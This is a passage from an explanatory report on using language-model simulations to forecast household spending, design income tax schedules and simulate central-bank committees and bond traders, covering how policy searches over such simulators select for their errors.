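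A researcher could ask the model for the probability of each outcome and use those probabilities to draw an outcome at random for each simulated worker. This would restore some movement between jobs and unemployment, but that movement would be accurate only if the probabilities were accurate, and the benchmark does not test the model's job-finding probabilities.

The two mistakes would not cancel out in a simulated economy. The average unemployment spell lasts two months if half of unemployed workers leave unemployment each month, but almost 17 months if only 6 percent do. The bias was just as visible in the task that specifies how many weeks of unemployment benefits a state offers. If a model answers "unemployed" for nearly everyone, whether benefits last 26 or 52 weeks, the simulation would show that longer benefits have almost no effect on job-finding. A labour ministry could then overestimate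 the effect of sending people a cheque and miss the effect of extending their benefits.

### A transfer meant to raise spending by $10 billion

Suppose a government wants households to spend $10 billion more, and a simulation indicates that they will spend 35 percent of any transfer. Leaving aside knock-on effects in the rest of the economy,

transfer = extra spending wanted / share spent = 10 / 0.35 ≈ $28.6 billion

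If households spend only 5 percent, the transfer raises spending by $1.4 billion, a seventh of what the government wanted.

That calculation overstates the simulation's error because it uses the median response, 5 percent, while total spending depends on the mean. In December 2018, people said they would spend or donate an average of 17.2 percent of the gain, and the average was between 17 and 20 percent in the New York Fed's December surveys for the next three years. At 17.2 percent, the transfer would raise spending by $4.9 billion, so the models overstate the response by a factor of about two instead of seven.

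The benchmark's scoring favours the median. In an invented example, five households would spend 0, 0, 5, 20 and 60 percent of a gain, so the median is 5 percent and the average is 17 percent. The table shows the relative error of forecasting the same share for all five.

| Forecast for every household | Relative error |
|---|---|
| 0% (no change) | 1.00 |
| 5% (the median) | 0.94 |
| 17% (the average) | 1.08 |
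| 35% | 1.65 |

A forecast of 17 percent gets total spending exactly right but scores worse than assuming that nobody responds, because the median minimizes total absolute error. Choosing or training a model by this score therefore pushes its forecasts towards the typical household's response, even though a minority of households may do most of the spending.

A model can also have a lower error than a baseline and still get the average wrong. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a trained model on the annual spending of 1,060 real households in *S2-MAS*, a framework for simulating very large populations. The model's error was 3.4 percent lower than that of a perfectly rational simulated household, but its average forecast was 19.7 percent below what the real households spent on average.

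### What people did with real payments

The New York Fed's figures come from a hypothetical question, but economists have also measured what households spent after receiving real payments. In 2001 the US government mailed out tax rebates over about ten weeks, in an order set by the second-to-last digit of each taxpayer's Social Security number. That digit is effectively random, so researchers could compare households that had received the money with similar ones still waiting for it.

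*Household Expenditure and the Income Tax Rebates of 2001* (Souleles, Parker and Johnson, 2006) used this comparison to estimate that households spent 20 to 40 percent of the rebate on nondurable goods, such as food and clothing, in the three-month period when it arrived, and about two-thirds over six months. The NBER's summary of the study, *How Households Responded to Tax Rebates of 2001*, explains that economic theory had predicted little effect because a single rebate barely changes a household's long-term resources.

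The 2008 stimulus payments also went out in a partly random order. *Consumer Spending and the Economic Stimulus Payments of 2008* (Parker, Souleles and colleagues, 2013) found that households spent 12 to 30 percent of their payments on nondurable goods within three months, and 50 to 90 percent when durable goods, mainly vehicles, were included. Using separate data on shoppers, *The Economic Stimulus Payments of 2008 and the Aggregate Demand for Consumption* (Broda and Parker, 2014) found that a household's spending rose by 10 percent in the week its payment arrived.

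The table applies each figure to the $28.6 billion transfer. The pandemic row uses New York Fed figures on the three rounds of payments, which 401(k) Specialist reported in *Stimulus Spending Shows Focus on Financial Discipline*.

| Evidence | Share spent | Extra spending |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined 10% income gain, median answer | 5% | $1.4 billion |
| Imagined 10% income gain, average answer | 17% | $4.9 billion |
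| Pandemic payments, as reported by recipients | 25–29% | $7–8 billion |
| Imagined 10% income gain, predicted by leading models | 30–40% | $9–11 billion |
| 2001 rebates, measured over six months | about 67% | $19 billion |
| 2008 payments, measured over three months | 50–90% | $14–26 billion |

The models predict far more spending than the survey answers imply, but less than the studies of real payments found. If those studies are right, the transfer would overshoot its $10 billion target. The rows are not perfectly comparable, since they cover different periods and kinds of income. The measured figures are also uncertain. *Micro MPCs and Macro Counterfactuals*, a later study, describes some of these estimates as "very high", and even the published range for 2008 implies anywhere from $14 billion to $26 billion of extra spending.

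Stated answers can still be informative. According to research summarised by the Tax Foundation, most people said they would save the 2001 rebate or pay off debt, but spending records showed a larger spending response. For 2008, *Reported Effects versus Revealed-Preference Estimates* (Parker and Souleles, 2019) found that reported responses and estimates from spending data had similar averages, and that households reporting a larger response did spend more. Those households were describing a payment they had actually received. In an article about the research, Parker and Souleles say such reports can mislead for several reasons, including people's inability to predict their own behaviour in a hypothetical situation.

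A government planning a one-off payment should prefer the measured responses, because they come from people who received real money in much the same way. Correcting the simulation to match the median survey answer could cost even more than trusting the uncorrected simulation. A simulation corrected to 5 percent would imply that the government needs to send out $200 billion to raise spending by $10 billion. If households spent half of that money, as the lowest total estimate for 2008 implies, spending would rise by $100 billion.

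The choice of benchmark is harder for a permanent tax cut, because the rebates were temporary and the survey question, though it covers a broader change in income, only records what people think they would do. The survey answers are the right benchmark for imitating survey respondents, for example when a statistics office tests a draft questionnaire.

*HouseholdBench* contains the spending records needed to test models against measured responses. Researchers could ask a model to forecast each 2008 household's spending with and without the payment, and compare the average difference with the estimate of 50 to 90 percent. A match would be hard to interpret, because the model may have read that estimate. The models' figure of 30 to 40 percent might also reflect published research on rebates, since it falls within the range that economists have reported for nondurable goods and different periods.

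### Fine-tuning on ordinary household behaviour

The researchers also fine-tuned two freely downloadable models, Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.6-27B, on about 100,000 observations from the 18 baseline tasks. They left out the policy-response tasks to test whether learning about ordinary household behaviour would help a model predict responses to policies it had not trained on. They then averaged 16 answers for each household. The table shows relative errors on the numeric tasks.

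| Model | Baseline tasks | Policy-response tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.14 | 1.43 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| Fine-tuned, average of 16 answers | 0.87 | 1.13 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Fine-tuned | 1.00 | 1.18 |
| Fine-tuned, average of 16 answers | 0.87 | 1.03 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.84 | 0.79 |

Both small models did slightly better than Fable on the baseline tasks. This would suit a statistics office that wants to run a model on its own computers to keep household records private.

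The benefit of fine-tuning only partly carried over to policy responses. Fine-tuning reduced the smaller model's error on these tasks, and the researchers conclude from this that the improvements generalise. But even after averaging, the model's error was still 13 percent higher than that of a forecast of no change. Fine-tuning made the larger model worse, raising its score from 1.01 to 1.03 with 16 answers averaged. Both models improved on the policy-response tasks with categorical answers, such as whether a worker who lost a job has found another.

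The baseline data may contain too little about policy. They show how a household's spending usually changes from one quarter to the next, but not how it changes when a cheque arrives. The trees have the lowest error on policy responses because the researchers also trained them on those tasks, which no one could do for an untried policy.

Changing how the models learned numbers helped somewhat. Standard training treats digits as unrelated symbols, so if the right digit is 8, it penalizes an answer of 7 as much as an answer of 1. Adding a penalty that grows with the distance from the right number lowered the smaller model's error on policy responses from 1.30 to 1.23, but the gain almost disappeared after averaging.

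Averaging a model's answers makes a simulated population less varied. In the example of five households, a simulator that drew each answer at random from the true mix of 0, 0, 5, 20 and 60 percent would reproduce the public's average and variety. Yet its expected relative error would be 1.32, compared with 0.94 for predicting 5 percent for everyone. A fine-tuned model's single answers may therefore look inaccurate partly because they vary as real households do. Averaging 16 of them gives a better forecast for each household but a less varied population. For the leading commercial models, averaging two answers barely changed the numeric scores, which suggests that these models give nearly the same answer each time.

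Training on past policies might help more, but *HouseholdBench* has only four tasks based on real policies, and a researcher would have to reserve some of those tasks for testing.

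## Tax schedules designed on simulated taxpayers

A simulation that overstates household spending gives a government a wrong forecast. The same error can do more damage when a program tests many policies on simulated households and keeps the one that scores best, since the error may be the only reason that policy won. Researchers have already run such searches for income taxes.

### Simulated economies and familiar patterns

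The search for tax schedules grew out of simulations meant only to resemble an economy. In *EconAgent*, GPT-3.5 makes each household's monthly decisions about work and spending. If households want more goods than are in stock, the program raises wages and prices, and if goods pile up, it lowers them. Taxes follow the 2018 US federal schedule, and the program divides the revenue equally among everyone.

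The simulation reproduced the Phillips curve, the tendency of wages to rise more slowly when unemployment is high (a correlation of −0.62), and Okun's law, the tendency of output to fall when unemployment rises (−0.92). A rule-based model produced the opposite of the Phillips curve, with wages rising faster when unemployment was high.

But the program almost guarantees Okun's law. Every worker produces the same amount, so

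real output = constant × (1 − unemployment rate)

and output must fall when unemployment rises, however the households behave. The Phillips curve is better evidence, because it arose from GPT-3.5 cutting households' spending when unemployment was high. Even so, a curve with the right slope is compatible with many different responses to a tax. The *EconAgent* researchers accept that their agents need more realistic reactions to small policy changes before anyone can use them to optimise policy. When *Shachi* (2025) ran the same economy with other language models, it behaved differently with each. A successor described by Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *EconAI*, adds firms, long-term memory and an index of economic mood, but its main tests are again inflation, unemployment and similar aggregates.

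Hao and Xie (2025), in *A Multi-LLM-Agent-Based Framework for Economic and Public Policy Analysis*, moved closer to comparing policies. They gave five models a problem with a known solution, how to divide lifetime resources between working years and retirement. DeepSeek-V3 came within 5 percent of the solution 91 percent of the time, and Llama 3.1 405B did so 4 percent of the time. They then had each model represent an education group in urban China, from university graduates for the best solver to people with only primary schooling for the worst. When they varied a tax on interest from 0 to 100 percent, the simulated graduates were among those whose saving changed most.

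Hao and Xie had no data on how real households respond to such a tax, and they concede that they matched models to groups only coarsely. The matching also treats a model's arithmetic mistakes as the behaviour of less educated people. In the standard theory they used for comparison, saving stayed at around 28 percent whatever the tax. The theory's results came closer to the simulation's when they made its households four times as willing to shift spending between periods, and they suggested that standard models may understate how strongly people respond. This revises the theory to fit the simulation, even though it was the simulation that had not been tested.

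### Workers who maximise a formula

*LLM Economist*, by Seth Karten and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, uses a language model as a planner to search for the income tax that makes up to 100 simulated workers best off. The workers are also language models. The main experiments use Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

Each worker's earning power comes from a distribution fitted to the US Census Bureau's 2023 American Community Survey. The prompt adds an age, a gender, a job and a short biography. One persona is a 32-year-old start-up founder who sees higher taxes as a punishment for success, and another is a 45-year-old teacher who thinks the wealthy should pay more. The personas match census totals for each trait separately, so combinations of traits are only roughly right.

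At each step, a worker chooses between 0 and 100 hours of work a week:

pre-tax income = skill × hours

take-home income = pre-tax income − tax + an equal share of all tax revenue

In one version of the simulation, the program then calculates how well off the worker is:

U = (y^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η) − ψ × hours^δ

Here y is take-home income, η sets how quickly extra money loses value, and ψ and δ set how unpleasant work is. The next prompt includes a hint based on the result. For example, if cutting hours lowered U, the hint is that the worker should increase them.

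Workers in this version are searching for the hours that maximise a formula the researchers wrote. The better they do it, the less their personas matter. In the simplest case, where η is 0 and the tax is flat, the best choice of hours implies

elasticity of income = 1 / (δ − 1)

Setting δ to 3 gives an elasticity of 0.5. A δ of 2 would give 1, and a δ of 11 would give 0.1. The elasticity, which matters most for the tax, therefore comes from the formula and not from anything the language model learned about people.

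The other version, called bounded, does depend on how the model portrays people. The model judges whether each persona is satisfied with the tax schedule, and a dissatisfied worker loses a fixed amount of U. With this penalty, a rate one bracket away from what the worker wants cuts U by half. In one example, an entrepreneur earning about $180,000 is satisfied because a 32 percent bracket leaves 68 cents of the next dollar, above the target of 65. Karten and colleagues do not check such targets against those of real entrepreneurs.

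### The planner and its score

Each simulated tax year lasts 128 steps, which gives workers time to adjust. The planner then receives the spread of incomes and of U, its recent scores and the best schedule so far. It can move the rate in each of seven US tax brackets by up to 20 percentage points. Its prompt encourages it to try varied schedules early and settle on the best one later. Removing the instruction to settle lowered its score from 85 to 63 percent of the highest achievable.

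The score, called social welfare, is

W = Σ U(i) / z(i)

where z(i) is worker i's pre-tax income. Dividing by income gives more weight to the poor, so someone who earns $20,000 counts ten times as much as someone who earns $200,000. Many economists would accept unequal weights, but these weights also change when the tax changes how much people work. Suppose a worker has a U of 50,000 and earns $50,000, which adds 1 to the score. If a new tax leads the worker to earn $25,000 and U falls to 40,000, the worker is worse off but now adds 1.6. A planner could therefore raise the score by discouraging work. Pre-tax incomes stayed stable in the run the paper describes, so this planner doesn't seem to have done so, but a more thorough search might.

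### The comparison with Saez's formula

The main benchmark comes from Saez (2000), in *Using Elasticities to Derive Optimal Income Tax Rates*, which expresses the best tax rate through quantities that economists can estimate:

best rate = (1 − G) / (1 − G + a × e)

G is the value society places on an extra dollar for the people who pay the rate, relative to a dollar for the average person. The parameter a depends on the shape of the income distribution. The elasticity, e, measures how strongly people respond to the rate, and a higher e lowers the best rate.

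The result depends heavily on the elasticity, e. Diamond and Saez applied this theory to high earners in *The Case for a Progressive Tax*. According to a critique from the Cato Institute, they calculated that a top rate of 73 percent raises the most revenue if e is 0.25. The same calculation gives about 87 percent if e is 0.1 and 40 percent if e is 1.

In the main comparisons in *LLM Economist*, the planner's tax schedules scored lower than the Saez schedules, although the abstract describes the planner as improving welfare relative to Saez's solutions. With seven brackets and bounded workers, the planner's schedule scored 93 percent higher than current US rates, while a tuned Saez-style schedule scored 114 percent higher. The Saez schedule also scored higher than the planner's with three brackets and workers who follow only the formula. The two methods were not independent, because the researchers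 found the Saez schedules by adjusting the planner's solution.

The 93 percent gain over US rates is also hard to interpret. Removing the dissatisfaction penalty can double a worker's U, so much of the gain could come from satisfying the personas rather than from better incomes or shorter hours.

In the voting variant, workers elect the planner each tax year after reading the candidates' platforms. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and the third ended up about 25 percent worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare was sometimes higher than under a fixed optimal tax. Karten and colleagues suggest that voting lessens the Lucas critique because the rules can change along with the economy. Voting lets the simulated government adapt, but it doesn't make the simulated workers respond to a tax as people would.

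The researchers compared only the income distribution with human data, and they had fitted it to those data. They did not check the simulated workers' hours, satisfaction or votes. The tax responses would have been the easiest to check, since economists have estimated them many times. Apart from voting, the simulated workers can respond to a tax only by changing their hours, whereas real high earners can also move income into forms with lower taxes or bargain less hard for pay. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Determining the optimal U.S. tax rate for high earners* (2015) reports that when Piketty, Saez and Stantcheva separated three kinds of response instead of using a single elasticity, their optimal top tax rate rose from 57 to 83 percent.

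Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *TaxAgent*, built a similar planner for 50 simulated households. The planner's score is equality multiplied by average household wealth, and it scored higher than the US schedule, a Saez schedule and an economy with no taxes. The untaxed economy did worst, with unemployment above 10 percent, compared with 2 to 5 percent under the other systems. This is odd because the taxes only fund equal payments to all households, and standard theory predicts that such a scheme reduces work. Wang and colleagues regard the result as a strength of their simulation. If it is an error, a planner raises its score by exploiting it.

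### Why a search favours errors

For any policy p,

simulated value S(p) = true value V(p) + error ε(p)

A search picks the policy with the highest S. A policy can get there by being good or by having a large positive error, and a high score alone does not reveal which. Call the policy with the highest true value "best". The chosen policy scored at least as high in the simulation, so S(chosen) ≥ S(best), and rearranging gives

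ε(chosen) − ε(best) ≥ V(best) − V(chosen) ≥ 0

Suppose a government chooses the policy with the highest simulated benefit to the public. The simulator's error, measured as simulated benefit minus actual benefit, is then at least as large for the chosen policy as for the policy that is actually best. The difference between the two errors is at least as large as the benefit the public loses by not getting the best policy. This holds for any simulator and any number of policies.

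The effect appears even if the simulator's errors are random. Suppose all the tax schedules in a search would raise the same revenue, and the errors have a standard deviation of $1 billion. On average, the highest-scoring of three schedules will appear to raise $0.85 billion more than it would. The highest-scoring of 100 will appear to raise $2.5 billion more, and the highest-scoring of 1,000 $3.2 billion more. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment even when every estimate is unbiased.

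The planner can exploit the simulator's errors without knowing where they are. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point about AI systems in general, where keeping the outputs with high scores can be enough to select for the scorer's mistakes.

### A flat tax set by a faulty simulator

A flat income tax shows the size of the problem. If people report (1 − t)^e of the income they would report without a tax, revenue at rate t is

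R(t) = t × (1 − t)^e

Revenue peaks where the gain from a higher rate equals the loss from lower reported income:

(1 − t) − e × t = 0, which gives t = 1 / (1 + e)

This is Saez's formula with G set to 0, meaning the government cares only about revenue, and a set to 1, meaning the tax is flat. The table shows what happens if the true elasticity is 0.5 but a finance ministry trusts a simulator with a different one. It gives revenue as a share of the income people would report without a tax.

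| Elasticity in the simulator | Rate chosen | Revenue predicted | Revenue delivered | Loss compared with the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.715 | 0.274 | 29% |
| 0.5 (correct) | 67% | 0.385 | 0.385 | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.250 | 0.354 | 8% |

Both wrong values are plausible. The Canadian research centre CIRANO reports estimates of 0.10 for incomes below $200,000 and 0.98 above, before adjusting for how being poorer changes the amount people work.

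When simulated taxpayers respond too little to taxes, the ministry chooses a rate of 91 percent, expects revenue of 0.715 and collects 0.274. The simulator's revenue estimates are wrong at every rate, but the overstatement is larger at the chosen rate (0.44) than at 67 percent (0.21).

When simulated taxpayers respond to tax rates more strongly than real ones do, revenue comes in 41 percent above the forecast. The ministry would probably be pleased with its simulator and never learn that a higher rate would have raised more.

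A better search increases the harm from the first mistake. Suppose a planner starts from a low rate and raises it in a simulator with an elasticity of 0.1. If it stops at 90 percent of the highest simulated revenue, the rate is 74 percent and the real loss is 2 percent. If it stops at 98.2 percent, the rate is 85 percent and the real loss is 14 percent. *LLM Economist* reached these same shares of its maximum score, 90 percent with Llama 3.1 8B and 98.2 percent with GPT-4o. Karten and colleagues reasonably count the higher share as better performance, but it is better for the public only if the simulator is right.

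### Why accuracy checks do not settle it

A simulator that passes a ministry's tests might still overstate the benefits of a policy chosen with it. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) examined this risk for ordinary statistical models in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*. They built an artificial version of the real problem of assigning refugees to cities where they are likely to find work, and designed it so that no assignment rule could beat a random one. The usual method, which uses a predictive model to evaluate the chosen rule, still produced an estimated employment gain of around 60 percent. Published estimates for real refugee programmes range from 22 to 75 percent.

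The method can fail even if the model is accurate on new data, the past assignments were random, and the rule is chosen and evaluated on separate samples. A model's errors can be small across the cases in its data and larger in the cases a new policy creates, and the search moves towards those cases. Of 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from such policies, 53 relied on this method. The gains may still be real. After Bastani and colleagues shared their criticism privately, one of the refugee-matching teams produced estimates that do not depend on a model, and these showed that its method improved outcomes.

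For the same reason, a good score on *HouseholdBench* would not be enough to justify a tax schedule found by search. The benchmark uses households living under policies that governments have adopted, but a planner can try rates that nobody has ever paid.

There is no public record of a government enacting a policy designed by searching over language-model agents. *LLM Economist* describes itself as a test bed, and its licence rules out commercial use. But tools for such a search are spreading. *Benchmarking LLMs for Community Governance Simulation with Life-history Narratives* (2026) comes with a public website that tests a local policy on simulated residents and writes a report. Users can feed the report back in to improve the policy before trying it on real people.

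### Discounting the winner and using several simulators

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to discount every estimate according to how unreliable it is. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for how much a winner's score overstates its true value. If the errors average zero across policies, it is

expected overstatement = (1 − h) × σ × κ

where σ is the standard deviation of the simulated scores, h is the share of their variance that reflects real differences between policies, and κ depends on the number of policies (2.5 for 100). Suppose 100 tax schedules have simulated revenues with a standard deviation of $4 billion, and a quarter of the variance is real. The winner will look about $10 billion better than the average schedule but will really be about $2.5 billion better.

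The discount makes the ministry's forecast more realistic, but applying the same discount to every schedule doesn't change how they rank. In the flat-tax example, the ministry would still choose 91 percent. Estimating h also requires knowing how some of the policies performed in reality.

Using several simulators can change which rate the ministry chooses. If it averages the predictions of the simulators with elasticities of 0.1 and 1, it will choose a rate of 78 percent and lose 5 percent of revenue, less than it would lose using either simulator alone. If it instead picks the rate with the best worst-case prediction, it will choose 50 percent and lose 8 percent. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops this worst-case approach for AI training by optimising against a set of plausible objectives.

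Some evidence suggests that variety helps when the simulated people are language models. *LOGIGEN* (2026) trained AI agents to carry out tasks for a simulated user. When the user's replies hardly varied, the agents kept scoring well with that user, but their performance rose and then fell when a different model played the user. Agents trained with more varied replies held up better.

Averaging works in the tax example because one simulator's elasticity is too low and the other's is too high. With three simulators whose elasticities are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, all below the true value, the average leads to a rate of 84 percent and a loss of 13 percent. Models trained on similar text could easily share an error like this, but they do not always err in the same direction. In Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, simulated residents of a Nepalese town spent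 only 3 to 4 percent of a cash grant, when people typically spend 20 to 50 percent. The leading models in *HouseholdBench* erred towards too much spending on its survey question. Changing the model in the town simulation shifted every outcome the researchers measured, so a ministry that uses only one model would not see how much its answer depends on the choice of model.

### Small steps and pilots

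A ministry can also limit the search to rates close to those people have already paid. Suppose the current flat rate is 40 percent and the ministry allows nothing above 45. The simulator with an elasticity of 0.1 will recommend 45 percent and predict 11.5 percent more revenue. Revenue will actually rise by only 7.7 percent, and it will remain 13 percent below what the best rate would raise.

*LLM Economist* caps each change to a tax rate at 20 percentage points, but the planner makes more than 20 revisions in a standard run. Each revision starts from the last simulated schedule, so the cap does not keep the planner near rates that real people have paid. A useful limit would be based on real evidence and would move only after the government has measured the effects of a change.

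The measurement can be worth more than the extra revenue. If revenue rises by 7.7 percent when the rate goes from 40 to 45 percent, and nothing else has changed, the ministry can solve for the elasticity:

1.077 = (0.45 / 0.40) × (0.55 / 0.60)^e, which gives e = 0.5

It now has the right elasticity and can work out that the best rate is 67 percent, with no simulated taxpayers at all.

An Austaxpolicy article on Carina Neisser's review of elasticity estimates for real taxpayers warns that the elasticity depends on context rather than being a fixed feature of people, and recommends using a range of values. A pilot among middle earners may reveal little about the rich, and people may shift income out of the pilot year if they know the tax is temporary. A ministry should therefore test the next step too, instead of going directly from 45 to 67 percent.

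The ministry should also plan the pilot before choosing the policy. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) proposes choosing policies partly by whether a later test could confirm that they work. A simulated planner might propose seven new rates with a different effect in each bracket, and no affordable pilot could measure those effects separately. A change to one bracket might appear less effective in the simulation, but the ministry could find out whether it worked.

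Another approach is to improve the simulator where a search would exploit its errors. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) does this by finding the policy for which the simulator is most wrong, collecting real data under that policy, and retraining. The method worked on standard control problems, where researchers can collect data wherever they like. A tax authority cannot impose a 91 percent rate just to test its simulator, and the paper leaves both language models and limits on data collection to future work.

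## Simulated central bankers, bond traders and policy experts

Central banks have published records of hundreds of interest-rate meetings and press conferences. Researchers have used these to test how well language models simulate the officials who set interest rates and the traders who react to their statements. This kind of test isn't possible for untried tax rates, because there is no record of how people behave under them.

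### A simulated rate-setting committee

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Kazinnik and Sinclair (2025), in *FOMC In Silico*, simulated it with language models. For each voting member, a model writes a persona from the person's biography, career, political affiliation and recent speeches, with most weight on the latest speech. All members receive the same economic data and the same summary of regional conditions. Each persona states a preferred interest rate, and the simulated members then discuss the decision for two or three rounds. Finally, the program calculates

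final rate = w × chair's proposal + (1 − w) × median preferred rate

where w is the chair's influence.

For comparison, Kazinnik and Sinclair built a statistical voting model that starts from the same preferred rates but includes no discussion. It runs the meeting 10,000 times, each time giving every member some random private information. A member supports the chair's proposal if

|proposal − preferred rate| ≤ 0.20 × κ

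where κ is higher when dissent is more costly. With κ at 1, a member who prefers 4.20 percent would accept 4.38 percent but vote against 4.42.

Kazinnik and Sinclair (2026) applied both methods to the Fed's July 2025 meeting, when the target range was 4.25 to 4.50 percent. A second scenario adds political pressure that weakens the chair's authority, and a third adds a downward revision to the job figures. The table shows the results they presented at a European Central Bank (ECB) conference in March 2026.

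| Scenario | Average rate, language models | Average rate, voting model | Meetings with dissent, language models | Meetings with dissent, voting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 4.42% | 4.38% | almost none | almost none |
| Political pressure | 4.38% | 4.39% | 88% | 61% |
| Pressure and weaker job figures | 4.30% | 4.32% | 74% | 62% |

The baseline matched the real committee's decision to leave the range unchanged. But all six average rates in the table lie within that range, so every scenario would have passed this test. The committee moves its range in steps of a quarter of a percentage point, so the 0.04-point difference between 4.42 and 4.38 percent could not have affected the decision. The voting model does not independently confirm the language models' answer, because a language model supplied its starting preferences.

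The scenarios differ mainly in dissent, which the baseline got wrong. At the real meeting, two governors, Michelle Bowman and Christopher Waller, dissented in favor of a cut. President Trump was publicly demanding lower rates at the time, so the pressure scenario may describe that meeting better. One meeting cannot show whether dissent in 88 percent of simulated meetings is too high or too low.

Most of the extra dissent under pressure also appears in the voting model, which includes no discussion, so it must come largely from the preferences and voting costs fed into both methods. Kazinnik and Sinclair acknowledge that they calibrated the starting views and the cost of dissent instead of estimating them, and that the results depend to some extent on the prompt and the choice of model.

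### More than one meeting

Kazinnik and Sinclair also tested the simulation on 215 meetings since 2000, giving it the true previous rate each time. Its average error was 9.1 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), and it came within 25 basis points in 93 percent of meetings. In *Discussion of FOMC in Silico*, Holm-Hadulla (2026), an ECB staff member giving personal views, adds that the simulation was exactly right 54 percent of the time and that its average error was 29 percent smaller than the voting model's.

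However, the Fed changed its target at only about a third of its meetings from 2000 to 2025, so a forecast of no change would have been exactly right about two-thirds of the time and within 25 basis points at almost nine meetings out of ten. That forecast's average error would have been about 13 basis points, roughly the same as the voting model's. The language models had a smaller average error than this but were exactly right less often.

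In a harder test, each simulated decision became the starting point for the next, over 214 meetings. Errors built up and jumped when the real Fed changed course. For most of the period, the errors were still smaller than those of the voting model or of a standard formula based on inflation and output. The simulated members had only annual economic data, often from the previous year, which would have hampered real officials too. But a language model may have learned what the Fed did from its training data, and Kazinnik and Sinclair list this among their study's limitations.

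Holm-Hadulla points out that the simulated committee votes only on the level of the interest rate. When members choose a single number, the middle member's preference beats any alternative in a majority vote. Real committees also decide what to say about future rates and whether to buy bonds. With several issues to decide, there may be no option that beats every other, because one majority can prefer A to B, another B to C, and a third C to A. He also notes that simulated members differ only in their personas, while real officials who read different sources may form different beliefs about the economy.

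Kazinnik and Sinclair suggest using the simulation to explore scenarios with different chairs, committee members and shocks, not to replace policymakers. A government could use it to compare candidates for chair, but the personas rely on public information, and a candidate's speeches before appointment may be a poor guide to how they will vote afterwards.

### Thirty traders read the ECB

A central bank also has to worry about how markets will interpret its words. In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Umberto Collodel (2025), an economist at the Central Bank of Malta, tried to predict this from the text alone. Collodel gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the transcripts of 283 ECB press conferences from June 1998 to April 2025. For each one, the model simulated 30 traders with different attitudes to risk, biases and ways of reading the text. Each trader forecast interest rates on swap contracts lasting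 three months, two years and ten years.

Collodel measured simulated disagreement by the standard deviation of the 30 forecasts. For the market, he used the average daily gap between the highest and lowest rates over three days after the conference. He compared the two measures with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the conferences fall in the same order on both, from calm to turbulent, and 0 if the orders are unrelated.

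| Method | 3 months | 2 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Transcript plus three earlier conferences and market reactions | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.46 |
| Readability score, without a language model | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.03 |

Adding earlier conferences did not improve the ranking, but it made the size of the disagreement more realistic. The largest spreads in the longer-term forecasts fell from about 0.6 to 0.3 percentage points, close to the volatility seen in the market.

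In a third method, a stronger model repeatedly rewrote the prompt to raise the correlation on the first three-quarters of the conferences, and Collodel tested each version on the rest. The first rewrite raised the average correlation on the later conferences from 0.47 to 0.57. The next three did worse, and the last scored 0.35. These later prompts led to underestimates of volatility in crises, much as simulated traders in laboratory markets often stayed closer to textbook prices than people did.

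The successful rewrite included the instruction that the traders' disagreement "must directly reflect the level of ambiguity, surprise, or conflicting signals" in the transcript. The 30 traders never meet or trade, and the model writes all their forecasts in one table in a single reply. The simulation may therefore do little more than rate how ambiguous the transcript is. Comparing its results with an ambiguity rating requested directly from the model would be more informative than comparing them with a readability score, which mostly reflects word and sentence length.

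### What the model may have known

Holding back the last quarter of the conferences guards against overfitting the prompt to the earlier ones, but Gemini may still have seen the held-back conferences in training. Google gives January 2025 as the model's training cut-off, so at most three of the 283 conferences came later. Collodel sent each transcript separately and told the model to use only information available on the date of the conference. He argues that detailed accounts of volatility after ECB conferences are rare in public sources, but accepts that he cannot rule out contamination.

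The instruction offers little protection, since similar instructions failed to stop models from using later economic data. The model also only has to recognise that a transcript comes from the financial crisis of 2008 or the rate rises of 2022, not remember the volatility figures themselves. Some results count against simple recall. The first two prompts predicted crisis volatility one or two conferences late, and correlations measured over 12-month periods were low from 2006 to 2014, even though that period included famous crises the model could have recalled.

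Those shorter periods are also closer to the intended use. Markets can stay calm or turbulent for years, so a model can get a good overall score by distinguishing quiet years from crises. A central bank choosing between two drafts needs to know which would cause more volatility on the same day. From 2022 to 2024, the 12-month correlations for the two-year rate were consistently above 0.75. This is encouraging, but they compare different conferences rather than different wordings for the same conference.

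### Testing the words before release

Collodel proposes that central banks use the simulated traders to test a statement before delivering it. He tried this by having ChatGPT edit transcripts of the 30 most volatile conferences to remove vague phrases, contradictions and excessive hedging without changing the policy. He then gave both versions to Gemini. Disagreement among the simulated traders fell by 27.8 percent for the ten-year rate and 21.4 percent for the two-year rate. The effect on the three-month rate was small and uncertain. The edits tended to fail in periods of extreme stress, perhaps because traders already held very different views of the economy.

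The transcripts include the journalists' questions and the answers, which do not exist while a bank is drafting its statement. The editor was also allowed to resolve conflicts between the statement and the answers. A test of the proposed use would give the model only the opening statement and check its forecasts against the market's reaction to that statement.

No human readers judged the edited versions. Collodel used two different models so that ChatGPT would not be evaluating its own output, but he warns that both may share biases in how they interpret certain phrases, and says that human evaluation would be the gold standard. If a press office tries 50 drafts and keeps the one with the least simulated disagreement, it will also select for the simulator's errors, as a search over tax schedules does. The chosen draft may therefore lower disagreement in Gemini's simulation without being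 any clearer to bond traders.

The choice of reader matters a great deal. Collodel compared Gemini with versions of ChatGPT and Claude using

consistency = variance between conferences / (variance between conferences + variance between models)

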